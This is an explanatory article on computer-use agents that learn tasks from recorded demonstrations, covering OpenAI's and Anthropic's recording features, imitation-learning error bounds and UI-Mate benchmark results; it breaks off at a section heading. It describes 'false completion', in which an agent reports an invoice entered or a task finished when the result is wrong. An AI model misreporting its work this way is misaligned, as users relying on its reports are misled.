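# Edge cases and mid-task failures in computer-use agents taught by demonstration

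## What is a demonstration-taught computer-use agent, and what does a demonstration leave out?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a computer's screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. It works through the same windows, menus and forms as a person, so it can operate programs that offer no other way in for automation. Users have mostly directed such agents with written instructions. In mid-2026 two large developers added another route: OpenAI in June, and Anthropic in July, released features that let an ordinary user record a task once on a Mac and hand it to the agent from then on. The recording is a demonstration, meaning a record of a person completing a task that serves to teach an agent. (In some research another agent does the demonstrating.)

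Such a recording usually shows only the happy path, a run of the task in which every step works and no exception arises. People record tasks they already know how to do, while the software is working, using an ordinary example. The agent also has to do the task when conditions are different. An edge case is a situation within the task's scope that no demonstration showed.

For example, a clerk at a small American company might receive suppliers' invoices by email. She opens the attached PDF, opens the new-invoice form in the accounting program, picks the supplier from a list, types the invoice number, date and amount, attaches the PDF and presses Submit. A confirmation appears with a reference number. The task takes three minutes, and she does it several times a day. One morning she records it.

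### The agent's loop

A computer-use agent is a model run in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the user's request. The model, typically a language model that also reads images, reasons about what the screen shows and what should happen next, then outputs one action, such as a click at a given position, a string to type, a key press or a scroll. The software performs the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the process until the model declares the task finished, gives up or stops to ask the user a question. A May 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* summarizes this as "see, click, and type".

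The clerk's invoice might take an agent twenty or thirty turns of the loop. The agent sees only a still screenshot on each turn, so it can miss an error message that fades after two seconds. It also can't directly tell whether its last action worked. Its list of past actions shows the same click whether it hit the right button or landed beside it, so the agent can only find out from the next screenshot.

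A little notation helps to show where a demonstration can enter the loop. Write the agent's choice of action at step $t$ as

$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g, k, h_t, o_t)$

where $g$ is the user's request, $k$ is any further written guidance, $h_t$ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, $o_t$ is the current screenshot, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. The symbol $\pi$ (the "policy") is the rule that turns all of this into probabilities over possible actions.

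### What a recording can be used for

The oldest way to use a demonstration is to replay it verbatim. The software stores the clerk's clicks and keystrokes $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ and issues them again in the same order, so that $a_t = d_t$ whatever the current screenshot $o_t$ shows. If a pop-up covers the form, the keystrokes go into the pop-up. Macro recorders work like this. Robotic process automation (RPA), the business software that runs scripted sequences of interface actions, is sturdier because many RPA tools find a button by its label instead of its coordinates, and developers can add branches for known exceptions.

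OpenAI's "Record & Replay" instead turns a recording into a skill, which is a reusable written procedure, often one that a model has drafted from a demonstration, that the agent reads before acting. Despite the feature's name, Vaughan (2026) writes in the blog post *Record and Replay* that it is neither a macro recorder nor RPA. In the notation, the demonstration becomes part of $k$. The loop runs as before, with a fresh screenshot at every step, and the model weighs the procedure against what it sees, so a moved button or a different invoice number causes little trouble. It is harder to predict what the agent will do when the procedure and the screen really conflict, because that depends on the model's general training as well as the procedure.

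A developer can also use demonstrations as training data, which changes the model's weights $\theta$. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the model to predict the demonstrator's actions by making each action $d_t$ more probable given the screen on which the demonstrator took it. This normally takes far more than one recording, and the clerk can't read what the model has learned. She can correct a wrong rule in a skill by opening the file and deleting the line, but to correct a wrong habit in the weights, the developer has to find further examples that train it away.

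These uses can combine, since a model that its developer trained on many people's demonstrations can also read a skill drafted from one person's. In the two products below, though, the clerk's own recording reaches the model through the skill's text. Saving a skill does not retrain the model. OpenAI's guide *Record & Replay* describes the finished skill as "reusable context for the task".

### Two products, from recording to skill

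OpenAI launched Record & Replay on 18 June 2026 in the macOS app for Codex, its agent for coding and office work. The user picks "Record a skill" from a menu, adds any helpful context to a suggested prompt, and approves a request for permission to record. Codex then observes the user's actions and the contents of the windows until the user stops the recording. OpenAI advises users to state beforehand the goal and any inputs that will change between uses. Without that information, it is hard to tell from one recording which values are fixed and which vary. The clerk typed "1,200" in the amount field, but the keystrokes don't show whether that is this invoice's amount or a standing charge, though a model will probably guess correctly from the PDF.

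After the recording stops, Codex goes through what it captured and drafts a skill. According to OpenAI, the draft covers four things: the occasions that call for the workflow, the inputs it requires, the steps themselves, and a way of checking that the outcome is right. For the clerk's recording a draft might run roughly like this (an illustration, not real output):

- Use when a supplier's invoice arrives by email as a PDF.
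- Input: the email that contains the invoice.
- Steps: open the PDF; open the new-invoice form; select the supplier; enter the invoice number, date and amount; attach the PDF; press Submit.
- Check that a confirmation with a reference number appears.

To run the skill, the user starts a new thread, asks Codex to use it and supplies the values that are different this time. Codex does not have to repeat the clerk's clicks. It can use browser actions or installed plugins (connections to other services) where these are available, so it may reach the accounting program by a different route.

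OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Record & Replay*, calls the result an "inspectable, editable skill", and the user can ask Codex to refine the draft. The guide suggests adding "hidden preferences that matter" at this stage, such as naming conventions, field defaults and decision points. *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*, a journalist's hands-on account in Tom's Guide, similarly advises users to correct whatever the draft has misunderstood, then add the unwritten rules and exceptions that the recording could not show. Several of its sample prompts also include a checkpoint. For example, the expenses prompt has the agent ask the user to check the amount, category and receipt for each new claim. The article is an enthusiastic first look and does not describe what happened when a replay went wrong.

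According to OpenAI's guide, the feature "works best when the steps are stable and the success criteria are clear". OpenAI's notes for business customers, *ChatGPT Business*, likewise recommend it for "stable, repeatable workflows". Entering invoices fits that description on most days, but problems tend to come from the invoices themselves, even when the steps are stable.

Anthropic's counterpart, "Record a skill", arrived about a month later. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported on 21 July that it was rolling out to subscribers on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It is part of Cowork, the workspace in the Claude desktop app. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the user sends Claude a video of the screen together with clicks, typing and voice. A recording can last about ten minutes. When the time runs out, Claude receives whatever was captured, as if the user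 had clicked "Done", so a slow user could end up with a skill drafted from an unfinished demonstration.

Voice is the most useful documented difference between the two, since OpenAI's guide doesn't mention narration. Anthropic recommends talking through the work because narration supplies context that the screen cannot, "like why you skip a step or how you choose between two options". Skipping a step leaves no action in the video to learn from. If the clerk leaves the "purchase order" box empty because this supplier never uses purchase orders, the video shows the empty box but not the reason. One spoken sentence gives the agent both the rule and the condition under which it applies.

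Claude then shows a proposal card with either a new skill or, if the recording overlaps an existing one, an update to that skill. The user can expand the card to read the content, and can save or dismiss the proposal. Nothing in the guide requires the user to read the content before saving. Anthropic does not keep the video and audio, but a set of screenshots from the session stays with the task until the user deletes it. Like any other skill, the saved skill is a plain text file with a name, a short description and instructions. Claude uses the description, which can be at most 200 characters, to decide when the skill applies. Readers would disagree about whether a description such as "Enter supplier invoices" covers a credit note.

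In both products, the user's safeguard is to read a short document. This is a good way to catch a wrong step but a much weaker way to catch a missing rule, because the draft looks complete, running from the start of the task to a confirmation. The reader is also the person who left the rule out of the recording, quite possibly because she no longer notices that she follows it.

Published sources show little change to either feature since launch. OpenAI's release notes up to the end of October 2026 list no further change to Record & Replay by name, but in July OpenAI folded Codex into a new ChatGPT desktop app, and Tom's Guide found that the feature also works in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks. Codex and ChatGPT Work have since received new models, including GPT-6.1 Sol in late September, which OpenAI says is better at computer use. A clerk who made her recording in June may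 therefore have a different model reading the same file by the autumn, and the agent may behave differently in situations the file does not cover, even if nobody has edited the skill. According to Anthropic's guide, as of mid-August recording was still available only in Cowork on the Mac, and not on the Free or Enterprise plans.

### Four invoices the clerk never recorded

Suppose the clerk saves the skill sketched above and lets the agent take over. Most invoices go through, but sooner or later the agent presses Submit and the next screenshot shows a login page, because the accounting program has signed the user out. This is an anomaly, which means an interruption from the environment, such as a pop-up, a crash, an expired login or a loading error. The invoice is ordinary and the agent has made no mistake. The recording almost certainly doesn't show how to sign back in, partly because both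 companies tell users to keep passwords and other secrets out of their recordings, so a careful clerk signs in before she starts recording.

Someone has to sign in again, and the agent then has to check whether the first Submit went through before pressing the button a second time. A product can supply a rule for the login that the skill lacks. For example, when a website asks for a login in the ChatGPT Work browser on web and mobile, the user types the credentials into a login screen, hidden from the model, and the agent then continues. OpenAI announced this arrangement for that browser in August 2026, and it may not apply to a desktop accounting program.

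Another invoice comes from a German supplier and asks for 1,200 euros. The form has a currency field set to dollars by default. The clerk's recorded invoice was in dollars, so she never touched the field, and the recording contains no action on it. An agent that follows the recorded steps enters 1,200 and submits a bill for 1,200 dollars. The software works just as it did in the recording, and only the invoice data has changed. An attentive agent could notice the euro sign on the PDF, but reading the screen more carefully wouldn't tell it the company's rule for foreign invoices. One company enters the foreign amount and lets the software convert it, another converts at the invoice date's rate, and a third sends all foreign invoices to a particular colleague. OpenAI's advice to write down field defaults and decision points would cover this case if the clerk thought to include the currency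 field and the rule.

The agent can also make a mistake of its own. The supplier list contains Harlow Paper and, directly below it, Harlow Packaging, and the agent clicks the wrong one. The accounting program accepts either supplier, so it raises no error. Tom's Guide raises the same concern about calendar invitations, where two contacts may share a name. The wrong click is a mid-task failure, which is a step that does not have its intended effect after the task has begun, whether the agent or the software is at fault. The failed Submit at the login page was also a mid-task failure, caused by the software.

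Anyone who notices the wrong supplier can easily fix it by reopening the list and choosing again. This is a small example of replanning, which means choosing a new course of action after the current one has failed. But the clerk picked the right supplier when she recorded, so her demonstration doesn't show a form with the wrong name or how to correct it. If she had made the mistake and fixed it, she might well have recorded again to get a clean take, much as researchers sometimes cut error-recovery steps from the demonstrations they collect.

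The last invoice is a duplicate. The supplier sent the same PDF again as a reminder, and the company entered it three weeks ago. The agent can complete every step and fill in every field correctly, but it should not create a new record. Unlike in the other cases, the task should not proceed at all, yet the demonstration continues through to Submit. The evidence is also harder to find. In the other cases it is on the screen, as a login page, a euro sign on the PDF, or a wrong supplier name in the form that can be compared with the invoice. Here, unless the accounting program warns about duplicates, none of the screens in the recorded task shows the problem, and the agent would have to search the list of past invoices. The clerk did not search it while recording because she knew the invoice was new. An agent that finds the earlier entry should probably escalate, which means stopping to hand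 a question or the whole task to a person, because the repeated invoice number may instead be the supplier's typing error.

All four are edge cases, but only the expired login is sure to fail the skill's own check. With the euro invoice, the wrong Harlow and the duplicate, the agent presses Submit and the confirmation appears with its reference number, as the draft says it should. The clerk's single successful run showed what success looks like on the screen, and these three failures look the same. If the agent now reports that it has entered the invoice, it commits a false completion, which means reporting a task as done when the required result is missing or wrong.

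How bad such a run looks also depends on the scoring. Strict success counts a task only if every required final condition holds, while a progress score gives partial credit for the conditions met. Say the euro invoice has six conditions: the right supplier, number, date and amount in the right currency, the PDF attached, and the record submitted. The agent's run meets five of them, so it scores 5/6 on progress and zero on strict success. The duplicate would get full marks on either score if the checker looked only for a correctly completed record, and the company could pay the bill twice.

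## Why do a few demonstrations not settle what to do elsewhere?

The clerk's recording leaves her agent unprepared for other invoices in two ways. The first is ambiguity, because many procedures would have produced the same recording and nothing in it shows which one she follows. The second is compounding error, in which a small mistake can take the agent to a screen the clerk never visited, where it is more likely to make another. A more capable model can do a lot to reduce compounding error, but it can't extract a rule that the recording doesn't contain.

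### One recording fits many rules

Suppose the new-invoice form also has a field for payment terms, and the clerk picked "30 days" from its list. She may pick 30 days for every invoice, she may have followed the default on the supplier's record in the accounting program, or she may have read "payable within 30 days" on the PDF. For the recorded invoice, all three rules lead to the same click.

Further recordings help only if they include an invoice on which the rules disagree. Here is an imagined series of four:

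| Invoice | Supplier's default | Terms on the PDF | Clerk picks | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | constant, default, PDF |
| 2 | 45 days | 45 days | 45 days | default, PDF |
| 3 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | default, PDF |
| 4 | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days | PDF |

Invoice 2 rules out the constant, but invoice 3 rules out nothing more, and neither would a hundred others like it. Only invoice 4 separates the last two rules, because its PDF and the supplier's record differ, and a clerk who records ordinary examples will seldom include such a case. The PDF rule could still be wrong, since the clerk might accept the printed terms up to 60 days and query anything longer, which also fits every row.

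Researchers in programming by demonstration, the field that builds programs from a user's example actions, met this problem long before language models. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, give the case of a user who opens a newly created file called expenses.doc. The rule could be to open the file with that name, or to open whichever file is newest, and only one of these will work next time. Their approach was to keep every rule that fits until an example contradicts it. Let $H$ be the set of rules that the system can express, and let $D$ be the examples so far, each a pair $(i, o)$ of the application's state before and after the user's action. The version space is the set of rules that reproduce every example:

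$VS_{H,D} = \{h \in H : h(i) = o \text{ for every } (i,o) \in D\}$

Each new example can only shrink this set or leave it as it was.

Lau and colleagues built the idea into SMARTedit, a text editor that learns repetitive edits. In their worked case, a user wants to delete all the comments from a file of HTML, the code behind a web page. She moves the cursor to the start of the first comment, deletes the comment and stops recording. For the cursor movement alone, the version space then contains these rules, among others:

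- go to row 4, column 21
- go forward 42 characters
- go to the end of the next "sample"
- go to the end of the next "ample"
- go to the next opening angle bracket
- go to the next comment marker (the four characters that open an HTML comment)

SMARTedit's candidate rules included a search for "ample" only because the word "Sample" happened to come before the first comment. The system gives each rule a probability, and when the user asked it to continue, it ranked this rule highest. It proposed moving the cursor to the end of the word "example" in the next paragraph, with a probability of 36%. The designers had assumed that five-character strings are the likeliest search targets. "Ample" has five characters and the comment marker has four, so this assumption decided between rules that fitted the demonstration equally well.

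The user rejected the guess. SMARTedit's next guess, to which it assigned a probability of 26%, was correct, and her approval served as a second example. That example eliminated "sample", "ample" and the fixed rows and columns, because none of those rules leads to the second comment. Passing some other tag on the way to a comment eliminates the angle-bracket rule too. At the third comment, SMARTedit moved the cursor to the right place, assigning that move a probability of 93%.

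Lau and colleagues then tried SMARTedit on 30 editing tasks and counted how many examples of each it needed before it handled the rest correctly. For 18 of the tasks, it needed only one or two. This is encouraging for anyone who teaches from a single recording, but one of the system's designers gave the demonstrations, and the rules of text editing are simpler than a company's rules for invoices.

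The hardest task was converting an array of numbers from one format to another, an edit with 117 repetitions. After two examples, SMARTedit had a program that worked on the third through eighteenth repetitions. The nineteenth crossed from one row of the array to the next, and two rules that had given the same result until then gave different ones. The sixteen correct repetitions had provided no evidence about which rule was right, and SMARTedit chose the wrong one. By the researchers' count, the task needed 19 examples, but three would have been enough if the irregular one had come early.

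SMARTedit also couldn't learn when to stop. One task was to delete a marker that occurs two, three or four times in each bibliography entry, and the user had to tell the program when to move on to the next entry. The six computer science undergraduates who tried the system assumed it would infer the stopping point, and only one completed this task in the intended way. The clerk's duplicate invoice raises a similar difficulty, because her recording shows her pressing Submit but doesn't show when she wouldn't.

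More examples would often have helped, but the students did not want to demonstrate more than one or two repetitions. An agent that learns from a single recording therefore has to make most of these choices by assumption, as SMARTedit did with its five-character strings.

### One mistake leads to screens nobody recorded

Compounding error can occur even when the demonstrator's rule is clear. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates this with a driving game. A person drives around the track while software records each image and the matching steering angle. A program then learns to predict the angle from the image, which is the simplest form of behaviour cloning. Sooner or later the program steers a little differently from the person. The car is then off centre and the view looks unlike most of the training images, so the next prediction is likely to be worse.

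In Bagnell's account, the program failed about three or four times a lap. It was good at steering from the middle of the road, where the driver had always been. More recordings of the same kind didn't fix the failures. The program hadn't just memorized its training images, because it predicted the driver's steering almost as well on images that the researchers had held back.

An agent trained only on clean runs of invoice entry could go wrong in the same way. If it picks Harlow Packaging instead of Harlow Paper, every later screenshot shows a half-filled form for the wrong company, and its training data contains no such form.

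*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much damage this can do, which takes only a few lines to derive. The task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as a step can be). The demonstrator's expected total cost is $J(\pi^*)$, and the learner's is $J(\pi)$. The probability that the learner chooses a different action from the demonstrator on a screen the demonstrator reaches at step $t$ is $e_t$. The learner's error rate $\epsilon$ is the average of $e_t over the task, so $e_1 + \cdots + e_T = T\epsilon$.

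Until its first mistake, the learner has done just what the demonstrator would have done, so it faces the screens that the demonstrator would have faced. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. After that, the error rate gives no information about the learner, because it describes only the demonstrator's screens. In the worst case step $t$ and all the steps after it cost 1 more than they would have cost the demonstrator. There are $T-t+1$ of these steps, which is never more than $T$. Multiplying the probability of each first mistake by the damage it can do, and adding up, gives

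$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can spoil. With 70 steps and an error rate of 1%, a learner whose mistakes had no after-effects would average 0.7 mistakes per run. The bound allows an extra cost of up to 49, out of a possible 70. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the middle expression reduces this to about 25.

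The lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) give a three-state example that nearly reaches the worst case, which shows that it isn't just the result of a loose bound. The demonstrator moves from the starting state to a good state and stays there, earning a point at each step. The learner copies this perfectly except at the first step, where it takes the wrong action with probability $T\epsilon$. Averaged over the task, its error rate on the demonstrator's states is exactly $\epsilon$. The wrong action leads to a bad state that never occurs in the demonstrations, where the learner keeps choosing an action that leaves it stuck. It therefore loses $T-1$ points with probability $T\epsilon$, an expected loss of 48.3 points for a 70-step task with $\epsilon$ = 1%.

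The bound assumes that the task has a fixed length and that the penalty for each step is limited. The simple version above also assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action on the same screen. The error rate has to be measured on fresh runs by the demonstrator, since a learner may do better on the recordings it trained on. The demonstrator need not be especially good, because the bound only compares the learner with her. The bound is so pessimistic because its derivation assumes nothing about what the learner does after a mistake.

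If mistakes are easy to correct, the total loss can grow much more slowly with the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound of $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action could add to the loss if the demonstrator took over straight afterwards. Reopening the supplier list and choosing again might take two steps, so with $u = 2$ the bound for a 70-step task with a 1% error rate is 1.4 instead of 49. For a payment that has already left the bank, $u$ could be much larger. The bound also requires the learner to keep its error rate low on the screens it reaches itself, including those it reaches by mistake. Clean recordings can't ensure that, so Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, which collects the demonstrator's corrections during the learner's own runs.

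Bagnell therefore suggests reading $T$ as how long one mistake can do damage, rather than as the number of decisions in the task. A long task with many independent parts may then be less dangerous than a short one with an irreversible step near the start.

For a task that simply succeeds or fails, there is an easier calculation. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that nobody repairs, and the errors are independent, the chance of a clean run of 70 steps is

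$0.99^{70} \approx 0.49$

An agent that gets 99 steps out of 100 right finishes a 70-step task without an error slightly less than half the time. For the clerk's 25-step invoice, the figure is about 78%. To finish 95% of 70-step tasks, the agent would need an error rate of roughly one step in 1,400. Real errors are not independent, some steps are much harder than others, and an agent that repairs some of its own mistakes will do better than these figures.

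Under strict success, a run can fail only once, so it loses at most 1 however early it goes wrong. The extra failure rate is therefore at most $T\epsilon$, with no second factor of $T$.

### Longer tasks need not be harder to clone

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) ask how much error remains after training on $n$ complete demonstrations, and they identify conditions under which the answer does not depend on the length of the task.

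Version spaces provide a simple way to see how this can happen. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way on the same screen, and that her policy is one of $N$ candidates. The learner discards any candidate that disagrees with any recorded action. Now take a bad candidate, one that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in more than a fraction $p$ of runs. It matches all $n$ recordings with probability at most $(1-p)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any bad candidate survives is then at most $N e^{-pn}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

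$n \ge \frac{1}{p}\left(\ln N + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$

Lau and colleagues use essentially the same formula, a standard result of learning theory, to estimate how many examples a version space needs. The formula doesn't include the task length $T$. A longer run gives a policy more opportunities to go wrong, but a longer recording also contains more actions to check the policy against. If a bad run loses at most $R$ in total, the learner's expected loss is at most $Rp$.

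Foster and his co-authors prove a result of this form for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, a training objective that penalizes a model for giving low probability to the demonstrator's action. The result requires that the total cost $R$ not grow with the length of the task, which is true of a task that succeeds or fails as a whole. If every step can add a full unit of cost, the learner's shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, though still not to its square. The set of candidate policies must include the demonstrator's own policy and must not grow more complex with length. A single neural network that handles every step can meet the complexity condition, but a separate policy for each step generally would not. If the demonstrator varies her actions on the same screen, the error can shrink more slowly as recordings accumulate. In the paper's experiments, consistent with the theory,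 the learner's shortfall did not increase with the length of the task across two test environments, and on an Atari game it decreased slightly.

The 70-step calculation still holds. An agent with a fixed, independent 1% chance of a fatal error at each step fails about half of its 70-step tasks. The later result is about how small training can make the error, and it removes the reason to expect that longer tasks are always harder to clone.

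The condition about the demonstrator's policy is the most open to doubt. Bagnell, writing nine years earlier, called assumptions of this kind "generally far too strict". Large networks weaken this objection because they can represent far more policies than the simple predictors in his driving example. But the clerk acts partly on things that never appear on the screen, such as her memory that an invoice is new. No network, however large, can reliably reproduce a decision based on that memory if its only input is the screen.

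With 1,000 candidate policies, and both $p$ and $\delta$ set at 5%, the formula requires 199 recordings. It gives no guarantee for a single recording. Even with enough recordings, the guarantee covers only runs of the same kind, in the same proportions, as those the demonstrator recorded. If 2% of the company's invoices are in a foreign currency, a policy that gets every one of them wrong can still satisfy a 5% error limit. A clerk who recorded ten randomly chosen invoices would have about an 82% chance of including none in a foreign currency.

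### What carries over to an agent that reads the demonstration

The recording features from OpenAI and Anthropic give the model the clerk's recording only as a skill, so they do not clone her behavior. Ross and Bagnell's inequality holds for any policy, including such an agent's, but here it would seldom be informative. The agent may get the right result by entering the invoice through a plugin, even though its actions differ from the clerk's at nearly every step. Its error rate would then be near 1, which puts the bound for 70 steps close to 4,900, although the worst possible cost is 70.

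The more important difference is what happens after a mistake. A pure clone of the clerk learns only from her screens, so the derivation reasonably assumes the worst once the clone leaves them. A general model is trained on far more than her recording, probably including many login pages, error messages and half-completed forms, so a screen missing from the recording can still resemble ones in its training data. The theory doesn't predict how much this helps, so tests have to measure it. Bagnell's description could still apply on screens that are rare in the model's training, such as an unusual warning in a little-known accounting program.

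A skill learned from ambiguous demonstrations is just as ambiguous. Suppose the three companies in the earlier euro example, each with its own rule for foreign invoices, use the same accounting program, and their clerks make identical recordings of a dollar invoice. The agent then has the same skill at each company and sees the same euro invoice, so it has the same probability of taking each action. Because the right action differs at each company, the agent's chances of being right at the three can't add up to more than 100%, so on average it is right at most a third of the time. Even a better model can't exceed this limit without more information, which might come from a sentence in the skill, an answer from the clerk, or earlier foreign invoices in the accounting program, which are in effect further demonstrations.

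General training improves a model's guesses where there is a common practice to follow. A model that knows how accounts departments work would be unlikely to consider anything as odd as the "ample" rule, and would probably guess that payment terms come from the invoice or the supplier's record. General training helps least with rules specific to one company, which are the ones the clerk most needs to pass on.

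A written skill can also make the guess harder to spot. SMARTedit kept the rival rules and let the user step through their predictions until she found the right one. A skill with the line "Set payment terms to 30 days" keeps only one rule. When the clerk checks the draft, she will probably have the recorded invoice in mind, and the line is correct for that invoice. She would notice the problem only if she thought of a supplier with 60-day terms.

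## How does an agent follow a demonstration when the screen differs from it?

Suppose the clerk's skill includes the line "Set payment terms to 30 days", and an update to the accounting program replaces the list of payment terms with a box for the due date. The agent could search the form for a list that no longer exists, calculate the due date and type it, or leave the box empty and press Submit. The clerk would want the agent to type the date, which requires departing from her procedure.

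*UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes one way to build a computer-use agent that handles such conflicts. The agent, also called UI-Mate, is open-weight, meaning its trained weights are public. It works from a written instruction and can also take a demonstration. The results below are for its larger version, which has 27 billion parameters.

### A checklist that waits for the screen

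A UI-Mate demonstration starts as a record of every mouse and keyboard action, with a screenshot before and after each one. A model that reads images describes each action: what the screen showed, what the user was trying to do, what she did, and how to recognize the target by sight. The system then groups the actions into a few subtasks. Each subtask has a goal, a completion criterion that the agent can check on the screen, and a list of the recorded actions in words. For the clerk's invoice, the goals and criteria might look like this (an illustration, not real output):

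| Goal | Completion criterion |
|---|---|
| Open the invoice and a new form | The PDF and an empty new-invoice form are open |
| Fill in the form | The supplier, number, date and amount match the PDF, and the PDF is attached |
| Submit the invoice | A confirmation with a reference number appears |

The action descriptions identify targets in words rather than by the pixel coordinates a macro would store. One might read "click the blue Submit button below the form", and the agent then has to find that button in the current screenshot.

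In the notation used earlier, the written guidance $k$ becomes $k_t$, because it now changes as the task proceeds:

$k_t = (\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_N, \; v_{n_t}, \; u_{n_t})$

The symbols $\ell_1$ to $\ell_N$ stand for the goals of the $N$ subtasks, and $n_t$ points to the current subtask, which has completion criterion $v_{n_t}$ and action list $u_{n_t}$. The agent sees every goal, marked as done, current or still to do, but sees details only for the current subtask. In *UI-Mate*, a model given the whole demonstration at once could lose track of its progress and follow steps from later stages. This is a real risk with long recordings, such as a *UI-Mate* demonstration for a task in the game-making program Godot, which has 323 actions in seven subtasks.

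Once the screen satisfies the current criterion, the agent should output a special action, SUBTASK_COMPLETE, which moves the pointer on:

$n_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(n_t + 1, N) & \text{if } a_t = \text{SUBTASK\_COMPLETE} \\ n_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$

Unlike a macro's place in its script, UI-Mate's pointer can stay on "Fill in the form" for as many steps as the form needs.

However, the pointer moves whenever the model outputs the action, so the model that carries out a subtask also decides whether it is complete. If it misreads the screen, it can advance too early. The pointer also never moves back. Suppose the agent is about to press Submit when it notices that it picked Harlow Packaging instead of Harlow Paper. The form is already marked as done on its checklist, which no longer includes the steps for filling it in. The agent can still fix the supplier, but it must work out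 how from the screen and its own history.

A lot also depends on how the criteria are worded. Choosing Harlow Packaging would satisfy "a supplier is selected" but not "the supplier matches the PDF." Entering the clerk's euro invoice in dollars might still satisfy "the amount matches the PDF," and her duplicate couldn't be caught by any criterion about the form alone.

### Training the model not to copy

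The *UI-Mate* report treats the demonstration as guidance, and the live screenshot takes priority when the two conflict. If the workflow's next step is to type the invoice number but a pop-up covers the form, UI-Mate should close the pop-up first. No separate program enforces this rule, so the model must have learned in training when to trust the screenshot.

Ordinary training could easily teach it the wrong habit. In a successful run of a demonstrated task, the right action is usually the next one on the list, so a model could predict it fairly well without looking at the screenshot. The habit would do no harm until the list and the screen disagreed. The team therefore mixes three kinds of training example:

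- In aligned examples the workflow fits the screen, and the model learns to follow it.
- In partly misaligned examples some steps don't fit, and the model learns to correct them from the screenshot.
- In irrelevant examples the workflow has no bearing on the situation, and the model learns to ignore it.

Aligned examples remain the majority, so that the model still learns to use a good workflow when it has one.

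The team also hides part of each workflow during training. The model must reproduce every action of a successful run, but its input lists only the key ones. The omitted actions include scrolling, closing pop-ups, and clicking to place the cursor in a box. If the agent in a run closed an advertisement, clicked the number box and typed the invoice number, the workflow in the training example would contain only "type the invoice number". The model could tell only from the screenshot that the correct next action is to close the advertisement. This gives the model practice with interruptions that the workflow doesn't mention, at least the kinds that appear in the training runs.

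After training, the team shows the agent the full list of actions for its current subtask. According to the report, this works better because the trained model no longer copies the list blindly and can use the extra detail.

One part of the training pipeline, however, may have made it harder for the model to learn when it can safely change the order of subtasks. To produce examples, the team ran agents on altered tasks from AgentNet, an open collection of computer-use recordings, and scored each run on several measures. One measure was how closely the order of the agent's subtasks matched the demonstration's, so a run that completed the task in a different but sensible order would score worse on it. If filtering on these scores removed such runs more often, the model had fewer examples of safe reordering to learn from. The report presents no evidence of this effect.

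### What one demonstration added

The team tested demonstrations mainly on OSWorkerBench, its own benchmark of 100 office tasks across 41 applications, including Slack, Gmail and Salesforce. After each run, a program checks the final state of the applications against one to thirteen conditions. It doesn't compare the agent's actions with the demonstration, so an agent that takes different steps can still get full marks.

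UI-Mate attempted 33 of these tasks, each spanning three to five applications, three times with a demonstration and three times without. The instruction, starting state, step limit and checking program were the same in both conditions. The team ran similar comparisons, with five attempts per condition, on 30 tasks from OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, and on ten very long tasks it calls GameDev. Eight of the GameDev tasks take place in Godot.

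| Tasks | Measure | Without demonstration | With demonstration | Tasks better / unchanged / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 from OSWorkerBench | Strict success | 17.2% | 35.4% | not given |
| 33 from OSWorkerBench | Progress score | 67.9% | 81.1% | 28 / 1 / 4 |
| 30 from OSWorld | Average task score | 40.3% | 65.8% | 18 / 8 / 4 |
| 10 GameDev tasks | Average task score | 76.8% | 81.2% | 4 / 3 / 3 |

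The strict-success figures for the office tasks correspond to 17 and 35 successful runs out of 99. Luck is a poor explanation for the improvement. If demonstrations had no effect and each changed progress score were equally likely to rise or fall, a split as uneven as 28 to 4 would occur about twice in 100,000 tries.

Runs with a demonstration averaged 216 steps, against 173 without one. The team attributes the difference to agents stopping too early when they had only the instruction. In one task, the agent had to sort six emails from potential customers, then update Salesforce, create calendar events and post to Slack for each promising one. Without a demonstration, it sorted all six correctly but processed only one of the two "Hot" customers before declaring the task complete. The demonstration showed the same sequence of actions repeated for each customer who qualified, and with the demonstration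 the average progress score rose from 53% to 98%.

A demonstration can prevent another kind of false completion, as in a Godot task where the agent had to set which bullet a game character fires. Without a demonstration, the agent chose the right bullet but attached it to one copy of the character in the current level instead of changing the reusable template. The two operations look almost identical on the screen, so the agent considered the task finished. The agent changed the right object when it had a demonstration, which included opening the template and checking for a small confirmation icon.

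Even with a demonstration of the same task, UI-Mate failed to meet at least one required condition in nearly two-thirds of its office runs. A more capable model may need demonstrations less. With instructions alone, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 71% strict success on all 100 OSWorkerBench tasks, compared with UI-Mate's 41%. In these tests, demonstrations seem to have helped mostly by making it clearer how to finish the work, which a better model can often work out for itself.

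The same trained model ran in both conditions, so the comparisons don't show how much UI-Mate's special training contributed. The team also gave the GameDev demonstrations to Kimi K2.6, a general-purpose model from Moonshot AI. Kimi's average rose by 5.0 points, slightly more than UI-Mate's 4.4. On these tasks, at least, a capable model could use a structured demonstration without the team's training mix.

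### How much these tests say about edge cases

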